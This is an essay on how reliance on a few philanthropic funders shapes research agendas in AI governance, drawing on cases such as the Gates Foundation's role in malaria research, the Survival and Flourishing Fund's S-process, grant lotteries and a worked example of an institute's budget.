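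A permanent university post offers more freedom, but outside funders pay for some university jobs. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, began with a grant from Open Philanthropy. A researcher on a two-year contract at such a center may depend on the foundation as much as someone at a think tank does.

Researchers can work for AI companies instead of relying on foundation money, but they then depend on an employer with a direct financial interest in AI policy. Independent institutes that sell work to these companies face a milder version of the problem. Epoch AI, for example, has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It says it looks for projects in which it keeps full editorial control over anything it can publish. Editorial control protects the conclusions, but a paying client can still affect which projects an institute has time for.

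Newer foundations are another possible source of money. In the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s current projection, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 54 percent of the listed funders' giving in 2026. The Astralis Foundation, also on the list, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, but it doesn't accept unsolicited requests. The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in Berlin in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, accepts applications from individuals. Its subjects include international agreements and AI's gradual effects on people's social behavior, so the political scientist might have a chance there.

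Some apparent alternatives to Coefficient Giving receive money from it. In September 2026 it gave BlueDot Impact its program for people changing careers, along with a grant to support it. Applicants now deal with BlueDot's staff, but part of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

Several of the newer grantmakers also know each other well. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time. The OpenAI Foundation has hired senior staff from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. These hires bring useful experience and may disagree with their former colleagues. But if one of these funders turns a researcher down, she can't assume that the next will judge her work fully independently.

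The largest new source of money may be AI companies' own shares. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion. The forecast assumes that both companies go public, and the amount would shrink if their shares fell. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' value, and that the money could run short when people needed the scrutiny most.

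Berger told an interviewer that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that philanthropy can build safeguards faster than governments do. Coefficient Giving also gives away its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies, by default to a malaria charity, so that it won't profit from the policies its grantees study. This policy covers its own investments, but not those of a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares. A researcher who studies whether AI companies should pay for the harm they cause might leave a funder with strong opinions about AI and then depend on donors who could lose money if she finds that the companies should pay.

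### What researchers have said

Few people in AI governance have described this kind of career dependence under their own names. Those who speak publicly mostly discuss the fear of offending funders. Some of the most specific accounts come from technical AI safety, where Open Philanthropy was also the largest philanthropic funder.

Neel Nanda, a technical researcher, wrote that Open Philanthropy had approved a grant to him and then reduced it by the amount of a smaller grant from another funder. He considered this "extremely reasonable." The money was to cover his salary for a fixed period, and he wouldn't have worked longer if he had received both grants in full.

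A commenter, relaying an account from an anonymous person involved, wrote that a project had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund while Open Philanthropy was still considering its application. Open Philanthropy then offered enough for the smaller of two budgets, minus the $200,000. The person involved found it "pretty off" that Open Philanthropy had done this without talking to the other fund. The commenter had first written that Open Philanthropy promised the project a grant and then cut it when the other fund offered money too, but apologized for getting the order of events wrong after checking with the person. An Open Philanthropy employee couldn't identify the project, but agreed that a funder shouldn't fully offset new money after agreeing to a grant.

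If this account is right, finding a second funder made the project less dependent on the first but no larger. The same thing could happen to the political scientist if she raised $50,000 for a chapter on cities and the foundation cut its grant by the same amount. The correction also shows why hearsay needs care, since the first version described a funder as breaking a promise it hadn't made.

An online critic argued that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for winning money for technical alignment research. A commenter who had spent time in Berkeley described grantmakers and grantees who shared offices, friends and parties, and sometimes dated. But the same commenter listed public grants from 2021 and 2022 that included $14.4 million for professors at many universities. Another reader pointed out that people who work on alignment tend both to meet the funder's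 staff and to win its grants, even if knowing the staff doesn't help. These accounts make it plausible that a few people's opinions influence much of the field, but none of them shows that a researcher lost a career over a choice of question.

### Malaria research and the Gates Foundation

Concern about reviewers who share a funder predates AI governance. In late 2007, Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), sent WHO's director general a memo about the Gates Foundation. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) made the memo public in the *New York Times*. Kochi called the foundation's money crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences." He wrote that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" whose members' research funding was linked. Because each had an interest in protecting the others' work, he wrote,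 independent reviewers were getting harder to find.

Kochi's example was a plan to give babies an older malaria drug when they came in for their vaccinations. Early studies found that it cut malaria cases by about a quarter. But each dose worked for only a month, resistance to the drug was growing, and the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions. Kochi wrote that when WHO raised objections, the foundation and the scientists it backed responded with "intense and aggressive opposition."

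Tadataka Yamada, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health program, disagreed with Kochi's conclusions. He said the foundation didn't second-guess the scientists it backed or hold them captive, and that it encouraged a lot of outside review. WHO's spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department and said the committees that set WHO's policies included people who received no Gates money.

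Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right," but believed that scientists feared the foundation's head of malaria rather than the foundation itself. Yamada called that unfair to her. If Attaran was right, replacing her might have helped a great deal. In a field with more funders, scientists who found her difficult could also have applied to another funder.

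The memo gives one official's impression and has no count of how many reviewers shared funding with the people they reviewed. Kochi also had a stake, because he thought the foundation was encroaching on WHO's role in setting policy. GiveWell (2009) quotes a blog that accused him of rushing to the press doubtful figures on malaria deaths that WHO's own report later contradicted. He may still be right about the reviewers, but his claim needs other evidence.

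The people who knew the Gates Foundation best tended to depend on its money. In *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to the *Lancet*, recipients of large Gates malaria awards disputed a separate critique of the foundation's grants. They argued that the critique had overlooked money that the main grantees passed on to others. Anyone can check that claim, but an outsider could hardly tell how much of the recipients' support for the foundation came from gratitude, caution or better information.

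The foundation's money had also made the field much larger. In the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research, and drug companies had largely given up on it. The Gates Foundation then put in about $1.2 billion from 2000 to early 2008, or roughly $150 million a year. Without that money, many of the scientists in Kochi's "cartel" might not have been studying malaria. A field can gain researchers while becoming more dependent on one funder, and this may be true of AI governance.

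### What happened when star scientists died

Powerful people can keep others out of a field without controlling its grants or journals. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared the small subfields in which each had recently published with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

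After a star's death, former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more, and after five years their extra papers made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of the growth came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its mainstream questions but drew on newer ideas from other areas. Non-collaborators also published about 38 percent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 percent.

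Few of the stars had held positions that let them block these outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only 3 of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and 3 edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders. The growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, which fits this explanation.

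Collaborators may have kept some subfields closed after the star died. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14 percent where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, but didn't clearly rise where more of them had. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the two groups of subfields may differ in other ways. They also draw no policy conclusions, because the newcomers didn't publish more overall, and so must have published less on other subjects, and because a young field may benefit from leaders who keep it to a shared set of methods.

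A foundation's reputation could discourage outsiders, such as a law professor who studies welfare software, much as the main funder's priorities discourage the imaginary John Doe.

A funder's departure would differ from a star scientist's death because NIH kept funding the subfields after their stars died, so outsiders could get grants to work in them. If a dominant funder left AI governance, the law professor might feel more welcome, but most of the institutes that could have hired her would be laying people off.

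## What funders, institutes and researchers can change, and at what cost

If the foundation gives the political scientist five years of funding instead of two, she can follow the three ministries and wait for one of them to buy an AI system. But the longer grant doesn't help the applicants the foundation refused because they study cities, or the student whose course never mentioned welfare offices. It may even hurt them by leaving less money for newcomers.

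Each remedy acts on only some of the ways in which funding shapes questions.

| Where the influence arises | What could reduce it | What that leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for proposals | Money for open topics; an agenda written before reading the call | Whom the funder picks |
| Choice of grantees | Outside panels, regranting, partial lotteries | People who never apply |
| Training | Checking a syllabus against outsiders' questions | Which jobs exist afterward |
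| Advice | An adviser with no say in renewal | Guesses based on the funder's published strategy |
| Renewal | Longer or unrestricted grants; a promised final payment | Whom the funder supports in the first place |
| Silence | Published limits and reasons for refusal | Limits the funder really has |
| Careers | Reserves, a ceiling on one funder's share, a second source | Other funders with the same tastes |

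### Leaving part of a call open

The US Air Force regularly holds competitions in which firms propose new technology. It used to specify in detail what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it added an open category, in which firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force would need. *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)* (Buck 2022) describes a study by Sabrina Howell and colleagues that compared firms scoring just above the cutoff for an award with firms just below it. Winning an open award made the military 7.5 percentage points more likely to adopt the firm's technology. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on adoption, but it made the firm more likely to win another award from the same program.

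The open category also attracted different firms, about half as old and half as large as the usual applicants. This difference matters more for AI governance than the adoption figures do, because think tanks don't make products that an air force could buy. A foundation could set aside a tenth of its governance budget for any question about AI, without requiring applicants to connect it to a catastrophe. Some of that money would go to work the foundation considers less important. If the winning proposals still cover the subjects on the main list, then probably either applicants don't believe the foundation's preferences have changed or the same staff are choosing in the same way.

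### Money with fewer conditions

Longer grants may not do much by themselves, since professors who imagined having one didn't, on average, plan to take more risks. A funder could also promise six more months of money to every grantee it declines to renew. If its grants last 24 months and it declines to renew one in five, the promise costs an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months of funding per grant, or 5 percent of the grant. The political scientist would be no more likely to win renewal, but she would have more time to find another job if she were turned down. If grantees still wait until just after a renewal to start slow projects, the promise hasn't reassured them.

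The largest test of unrestricted money comes from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations in five years. Many of the gifts came as a surprise. Recipients could spend them on anything, at any time, and had to report little or nothing. The Center for Effective Philanthropy studied the recipients for three years. Its last report on them, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), draws on a survey of 813 organizations and compares recipients' tax filings with those of similar nonprofits. The median gift was $5 million, or 77 percent of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

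Two years after Scott's gift, recipients' reserves could cover about twice as many months of spending as the comparison group's. Fewer than 10 percent of those surveyed expected a lot of difficulty covering continuing costs once the money ran out, although another fifth expected some. Only 7 percent said a funder had told them it was ending support because of the gift.

It isn't surprising that an organization has more in the bank after someone gives it nine months' budget. The comparison can't separate the effect of having no conditions from the effect of having more money. Scott also looked for groups with stable finances and a track record, which may have made them better at managing a large gift. (The Center for Effective Philanthropy received $10 million from Scott itself, but paid for the study with other donors' money.)

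There is less evidence that the gifts changed what organizations chose to do. Twenty-nine percent said they now pursued funding that better fitted their values and strategy, but only 10 percent had turned down a grant because it didn't fit. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues didn't survey the comparison group, so we don't know how many nonprofits without a gift from Scott turn down such grants.

A Scott gift also has no end date. By mid-2024, the typical organization that received one in 2020 had spent 60 percent of it. An AI governance institute with two years of general support has the same freedom to spend, but it has to think about renewal. A funder that gives up the control renewals provide can't easily correct a bad choice. If an institute has had unrestricted money for several years and its staff can't name one project the funder would have refused to pay for, the freedom probably hasn't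 affected its choice of questions. The staff may simply agree with the funder.

### Clear limits and advice without a grade

A funder can publish a list of what it won't support so that people don't have to guess. The list should separate the staff's limits from the donor's, date each change, and include examples of projects that only just qualify. When the funder refuses a proposal, the grantmaker can say whether the main reason was the subject, the plan, the team, the donor's limits or a shortage of staff time. Explaining 1,000 refusals at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work.

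This would help the founders of conservative AI policy groups that the donor would have been happy to fund. It also gives critics more to attack, which is why the donor objected to explaining decisions. A less obvious drawback is that honest reasons can strengthen a funder's influence. If the political scientist learns that her plan was weak, she can fix it and keep the cities, but if she learns that the cities were the problem, she has more reason than before to drop them. Nobody seems to have measured whether explanations do more to reduce needless caution or to draw people toward the funder's subjects. A funder can at least check whether its staff give nearly everyone the same reason, since applicants would learn very little from it.

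A funder can make its advice easier to ignore by separating the adviser from the person who decides on renewal. The adviser discusses ideas with the grantee and promises to keep the conversations out of the renewal file. Someone else then judges the grantee's published work and stated plans. The arrangement has failed if grantees start asking the adviser to recommend them for renewal.

But the person deciding on renewal now knows less. A grantmaker who has talked with the political scientist every few months may know that her ministry study is going well, while someone who sees only published papers will see no sign of progress. Separating the two roles could therefore make renewal harder for the slow projects that longer grants are meant to protect. One way to avoid this is to let the grantee decide whether the adviser may talk to the person deciding on renewal.

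The Survival and Flourishing Fund avoids some of the problem by giving applicants no individual guidance, so nobody there will suggest that the political scientist add a chapter on national governments. Applicants who know the evaluators socially may still have a better idea of what the evaluators like.

### Letting other people choose

An outside panel works best if the funder gives it a fixed part of the budget, appoints its members for a limited term, and agrees in advance to accept their choices. The drawbacks are that it takes up the members' time and loses what the staff know. If all the members depend on the same funder, the panel may be no more varied than the staff. To check, the staff could privately rank the proposals before the panel meets. If their ranking nearly matches the panel's choices year after year, the panel isn't changing much about what gets funded.

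In regranting, a funder lets other individuals allocate part of its money on their own judgment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has "Speculators," chosen by Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, who can approve early grants. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Applicants also need one of these grants to be sure of a place in a main funding round, so the Speculators partly control who gets considered. Regranting is quick because one person can act on a hunch, but that also means it can favor people the regranters already know. If most of their grantees would have been funded anyway, the funder has gained little besides speed.

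The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds offer a working alternative to having one grantmaker champion each proposal. According to the fund's description (2023), each evaluator estimates how valuable more money would be to each applicant. Software then simulates the evaluators taking turns giving money to whatever they value most. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates. The donor decides how much to rely on each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

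An invented example shows why taking turns matters. Three evaluators score four projects out of 10. Each project costs $100,000, and there is $300,000 to give away.

| Project | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How cities buy AI | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| How national governments buy AI | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Verifying treaties | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Testing advanced models | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

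A funder that chose projects by the evaluators' average estimate would fund everything except the study of cities. If the evaluators take turns choosing, A funds cities, B funds national governments and C funds treaties. The political scientist then needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, but the project with the highest average gets nothing. The fund openly accepts this trade-off and says its system generally favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025 it also used a simulated evaluator based on the average of everyone's estimates, which gave widely liked projects another chance.

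The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, broken down by panel. Twelve people worked in three panels that year: a main panel, one focused on freedom and one on fairness. All three could consider any eligible application. Four of the recommendations show how much the sources of support varied.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
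|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $34,000 | $538,000 | $0 | $0 | $572,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| A responsible AI lab at Cornell | $0 | $0 | $170,000 | $0 | $170,000 |

A panel may have given an applicant nothing because others had already provided enough, so a zero doesn't mean that the panel disliked the applicant. Still, the Cornell lab got all of its money through the fairness panel and might have received nothing without it.

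The drawback is that recipients can't rely on the money. GovAI got $5,000 in the second half of 2023 and $756,000 in 2025. It may have needed less in 2023, and $696,000 of the 2025 money depended on other donors giving too. The evaluators change every round, so an applicant can't build a relationship with one grantmaker, for better or worse. Each round also takes six to eight months.

The fund still depends on its donors under this method. Tallinn provides guidance on priorities, and donors keep the right to make grants that the process as a whole didn't endorse. The fund has added more evaluators than sources of money. If the evaluators came to favor the same projects, taking turns would produce much the same list as an ordinary committee. In 2026 the fund also set up separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, with different evaluators, partly to reach projects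 that earlier rounds hadn't supported.

### Drawing lots above a quality bar

In a partial lottery, experts remove the weak proposals, and the funder then draws winners at random from the rest. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes New Zealand's Health Research Council as the first major government funder to try this. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany adopted a version in 2017 (Avin, 2018, *Mavericks and Lotteries*).

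The Volkswagen Foundation's program funded risky ideas in science and engineering, accepting 183 of more than 5,000 applications over its lifetime. Foundation staff made a shortlist, and an outside jury read the anonymized proposals and sorted them into "top," "entry in lottery" and "not fundable." The jury picked some winners, and others came from a draw that included both the "top" and "entry in lottery" groups. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* reports that the draw led to more awards in minority subject areas, even though the mix of applicants hardly changed. The jury's winners and the lottery's winners produced similar publications and patents.

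The result on subjects is encouraging for anyone worried about a narrow field. The result on quality is weaker, because the foundation assessed its own program and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in so few grants. The lottery also drew only from the staff's shortlist, so it could not restore any proposals on unfamiliar subjects that the staff might have removed.

The British Academy began using a lottery in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Between 50 and 60 percent of applications pass its quality check. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said that more ideas that "go against the stream" were winning, and that people who lost could tell their departments they had passed the quality check. This may affect what researchers choose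 to study, because someone who knows she lost a draw has no reason to blame her subject.

The share of applicants who weren't white rose from 25 to 35 percent under the lottery, and their share of awards rose from 19 to 34 percent. Shah had not expected the lottery to change who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond compared the program with two of the academy's fellowships and estimated that the lottery attracted about 500 more applicants a year (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation ... change the characteristics of applicants?*, 2025).

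More applicants can bring a wider range of ideas, but also more wasted work. If each of the 500 spent 20 hours on a proposal, they would spend 10,000 hours a year, mostly on unsuccessful proposals. Assessors may not save much time either. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports a 70 percent rise in applications. If a quality check takes half as long as a full ranking, that rise would leave assessors with 85 percent of their old workload. The academy has extended the trial to 2028 because it is too early to judge the research. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* calls the effects of such schemes "largely unknown."

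A lottery suits a £10,000 grant to someone who already has a salary, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether an institute with 15 employees survives. AI governance funders could sensibly try one for small first grants, with outsiders screening proposals for quality. The trial would be failing if the quality threshold rose until hardly any proposals reached the draw, or if those that did were all on familiar subjects.

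A draw would also produce unusually good evidence of how funding affects what researchers study. Because chance picks the winners, any later difference between their topics and the losers' could be attributed to the money, without the doubts about the panel's judgment that complicate the Swedish study. Funders rarely collect such evidence. Myers (2023) writes in *Experimentation at NIH* that NIH has never run a policy as an experiment. NIH once tried to limit how much money a single scientist could hold, which might have spread grants over more subjects, but it abandoned the plan after the people it funds objected.

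### When a second funder helps

A second funder widens a researcher's choices if it will fund work that the first refuses. If it rewards output that the first funder's money made possible, it can reinforce the first funder's choices, as in Holman and Bruner's model. Whitley and colleagues compared three scientific innovations in four European countries. According to Gläser and Serrano Velarde's summary, the comparison found that giving more bodies a say over research goals didn't necessarily bring in more varied interests. Unusual projects also became harder when different funders offered grants of similar size and length.

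Other researchers have used several funders to build their own agenda. Gläser and Serrano Velarde also describe Harsh and colleagues' study of computer scientists in Nairobi and Kampala, who combined money from different foreign sources. Their research was cheap to start and easy to divide into parts, so no single funder had to like all of it. Policy research is similar, in that one donor could pay for the political scientist's chapter on national governments and another for the one on cities.

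Before counting on a second funder, an institute can check whether that funder has supported groups the first one refused, and ask whether it consults the first one. The institute should also find out where the second funder's money comes from. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a program called Lightspeed Grants had similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest donor to both. The fund set its amounts after seeing Lightspeed's, to avoid giving anyone too much. That was sensible, but an institute that applied to both was still relying mainly on one person's money.

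The Survival and Flourishing Fund now offers some of its money as matching pledges, partly to give recipients more varied support. With a one-to-one match, a new donor's $100,000 brings an institute $200,000 in total. The institute's main funder could cancel the gain by cutting its own grant by the same amount, so the institute should ask in advance whether it will.

### What institutes and researchers can do themselves

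An institute can set a ceiling on any one funder's share of its income. If it gets *O* from everyone else and the ceiling is *c*, it can accept at most *O* × *c*/(1 − *c*) from its largest funder. With $900,000 from other sources, it could accept another $900,000 under a ceiling of 50 percent, or $1.35 million under a ceiling of 60 percent. If it now takes $2.1 million from that funder, it would have to give up $1.2 million to meet the lower ceiling immediately, or $750,000 to meet the higher one. A target for three years' time is more realistic, though it does harm if the institute meets it mainly by shrinking.

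Reserves let an institute refuse a bad offer or take time to look for a better one. But money held in reserve isn't funding research, and a donor may conclude that the institute needs less help. Reserves also give researchers no extra freedom if the director is never willing to use them.

Keeping a record of where each research question came from costs almost nothing. When a project starts, someone writes down who first suggested the question, when, what the staff would otherwise have done, and which funders had already discussed it. The record can show a pattern that no one would remember clearly two years later. If staff write "our idea" in every entry, they are probably recording what they would like to be true.

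A researcher can do something similar before she reads a call for proposals. She ranks the questions she most wants to answer, gives her reasons, and sends the dated list to a colleague. After drafting her proposal, she compares the two. She may decide that the funder's question is better, but she will know that she changed her mind. This takes an afternoon. The comparison won't help much if she has followed the funder's work for so long that her list already resembles its call.

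She should also look for a second funder near the start of a grant, when she will still have money if she is refused. Some funders require preparation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, can't recommend money for an individual without a fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that agrees to receive the money. The search takes time away from research, and it hasn't worked if every new funder wants the same half of her proposal.

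### An institute with eight months left

The figures in this case are illustrative. An AI governance institute has 15 employees and spends $3 million a year. One funder provides $2.1 million of that, or 70 percent, as general support, and the grant ends in eight months. The institute has $500,000 in reserve. If the funder left and nothing else changed, the institute would lose $175,000 a month and run out of money in less than three months.

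Before anyone drafts a renewal proposal, the director asks the researchers what they want to study. The researchers rank ten questions and record where each came from. Four came from conversations with the main funder, and two of those rank highest because the researchers think they matter most. A study of how cities buy AI, which would cost $180,000, comes third. It wasn't in the last proposal because everyone assumed the funder wouldn't want it.

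With seven months left on the current grant, the director asks the funder whether including the study would hurt the application. She also asks for a three-year grant, a decision at least three months before the current grant ends, and a final payment if the funder turns the application down. She worries that asking will make the institute sound nervous, but it is easier to ask now than after a refusal.

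She then looks for money for the cities. Even an open Survival and Flourishing Fund round could take until the grant ends or longer, so she applies there for the following year. She also approaches three donors who can decide faster. One offers $200,000 a year, and the main funder confirms that it won't deduct this from its own grant. The institute now has $1.1 million a year from other sources.

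With four months left, the main funder offers either $2.1 million a year for two years or $1.8 million a year for three, with six months at half funding if it later decides to leave. One board member would rather apply a 50 percent ceiling immediately.

| | Two-year offer | Three-year offer | 50 percent ceiling now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder, per year | $2.1 million | $1.8 million | $1.1 million |
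| Other sources, per year | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Total, per year | $3.2 million | $2.9 million | $2.2 million |
| Main funder's share | 66% | 62% | 50% |

The ceiling would eliminate about four jobs, and the main funder was paying for work on some of the questions the researchers ranked highest. The director recommends the three-year offer. She also proposes spending only $2.75 million a year, which would cut one post and part of another. After three years the reserve would be $950,000, enough to cover about four months of spending instead of two. The institute would still depend heavily on one funder, but it could start a slow study and survive a late funding decision.

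The funder might instead have offered $1.5 million a year, all of it for testing advanced models. Its share of the budget would have fallen to 58 percent, but its control over the work would have increased. The institute would probably have had to accept, because its other $1.1 million pays for only five or six people. It could still have studied cities with the new donor's money, and the record would have shown which other questions it dropped and why.

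If the funder had refused with three months left, the director could have immediately cut spending to $150,000 a month, keeping nine people. Leaving aside severance pay, the institute would have saved $300,000 before the grant ended, and its reserve would then have lasted almost 14 months. If the funder had refused on the last day, the reserve would have lasted less than nine months with the same cuts. In either case, the director would have had to decide which questions those nine people kept, and she could have used the ranking they made before anyone thought about what the funder wanted.
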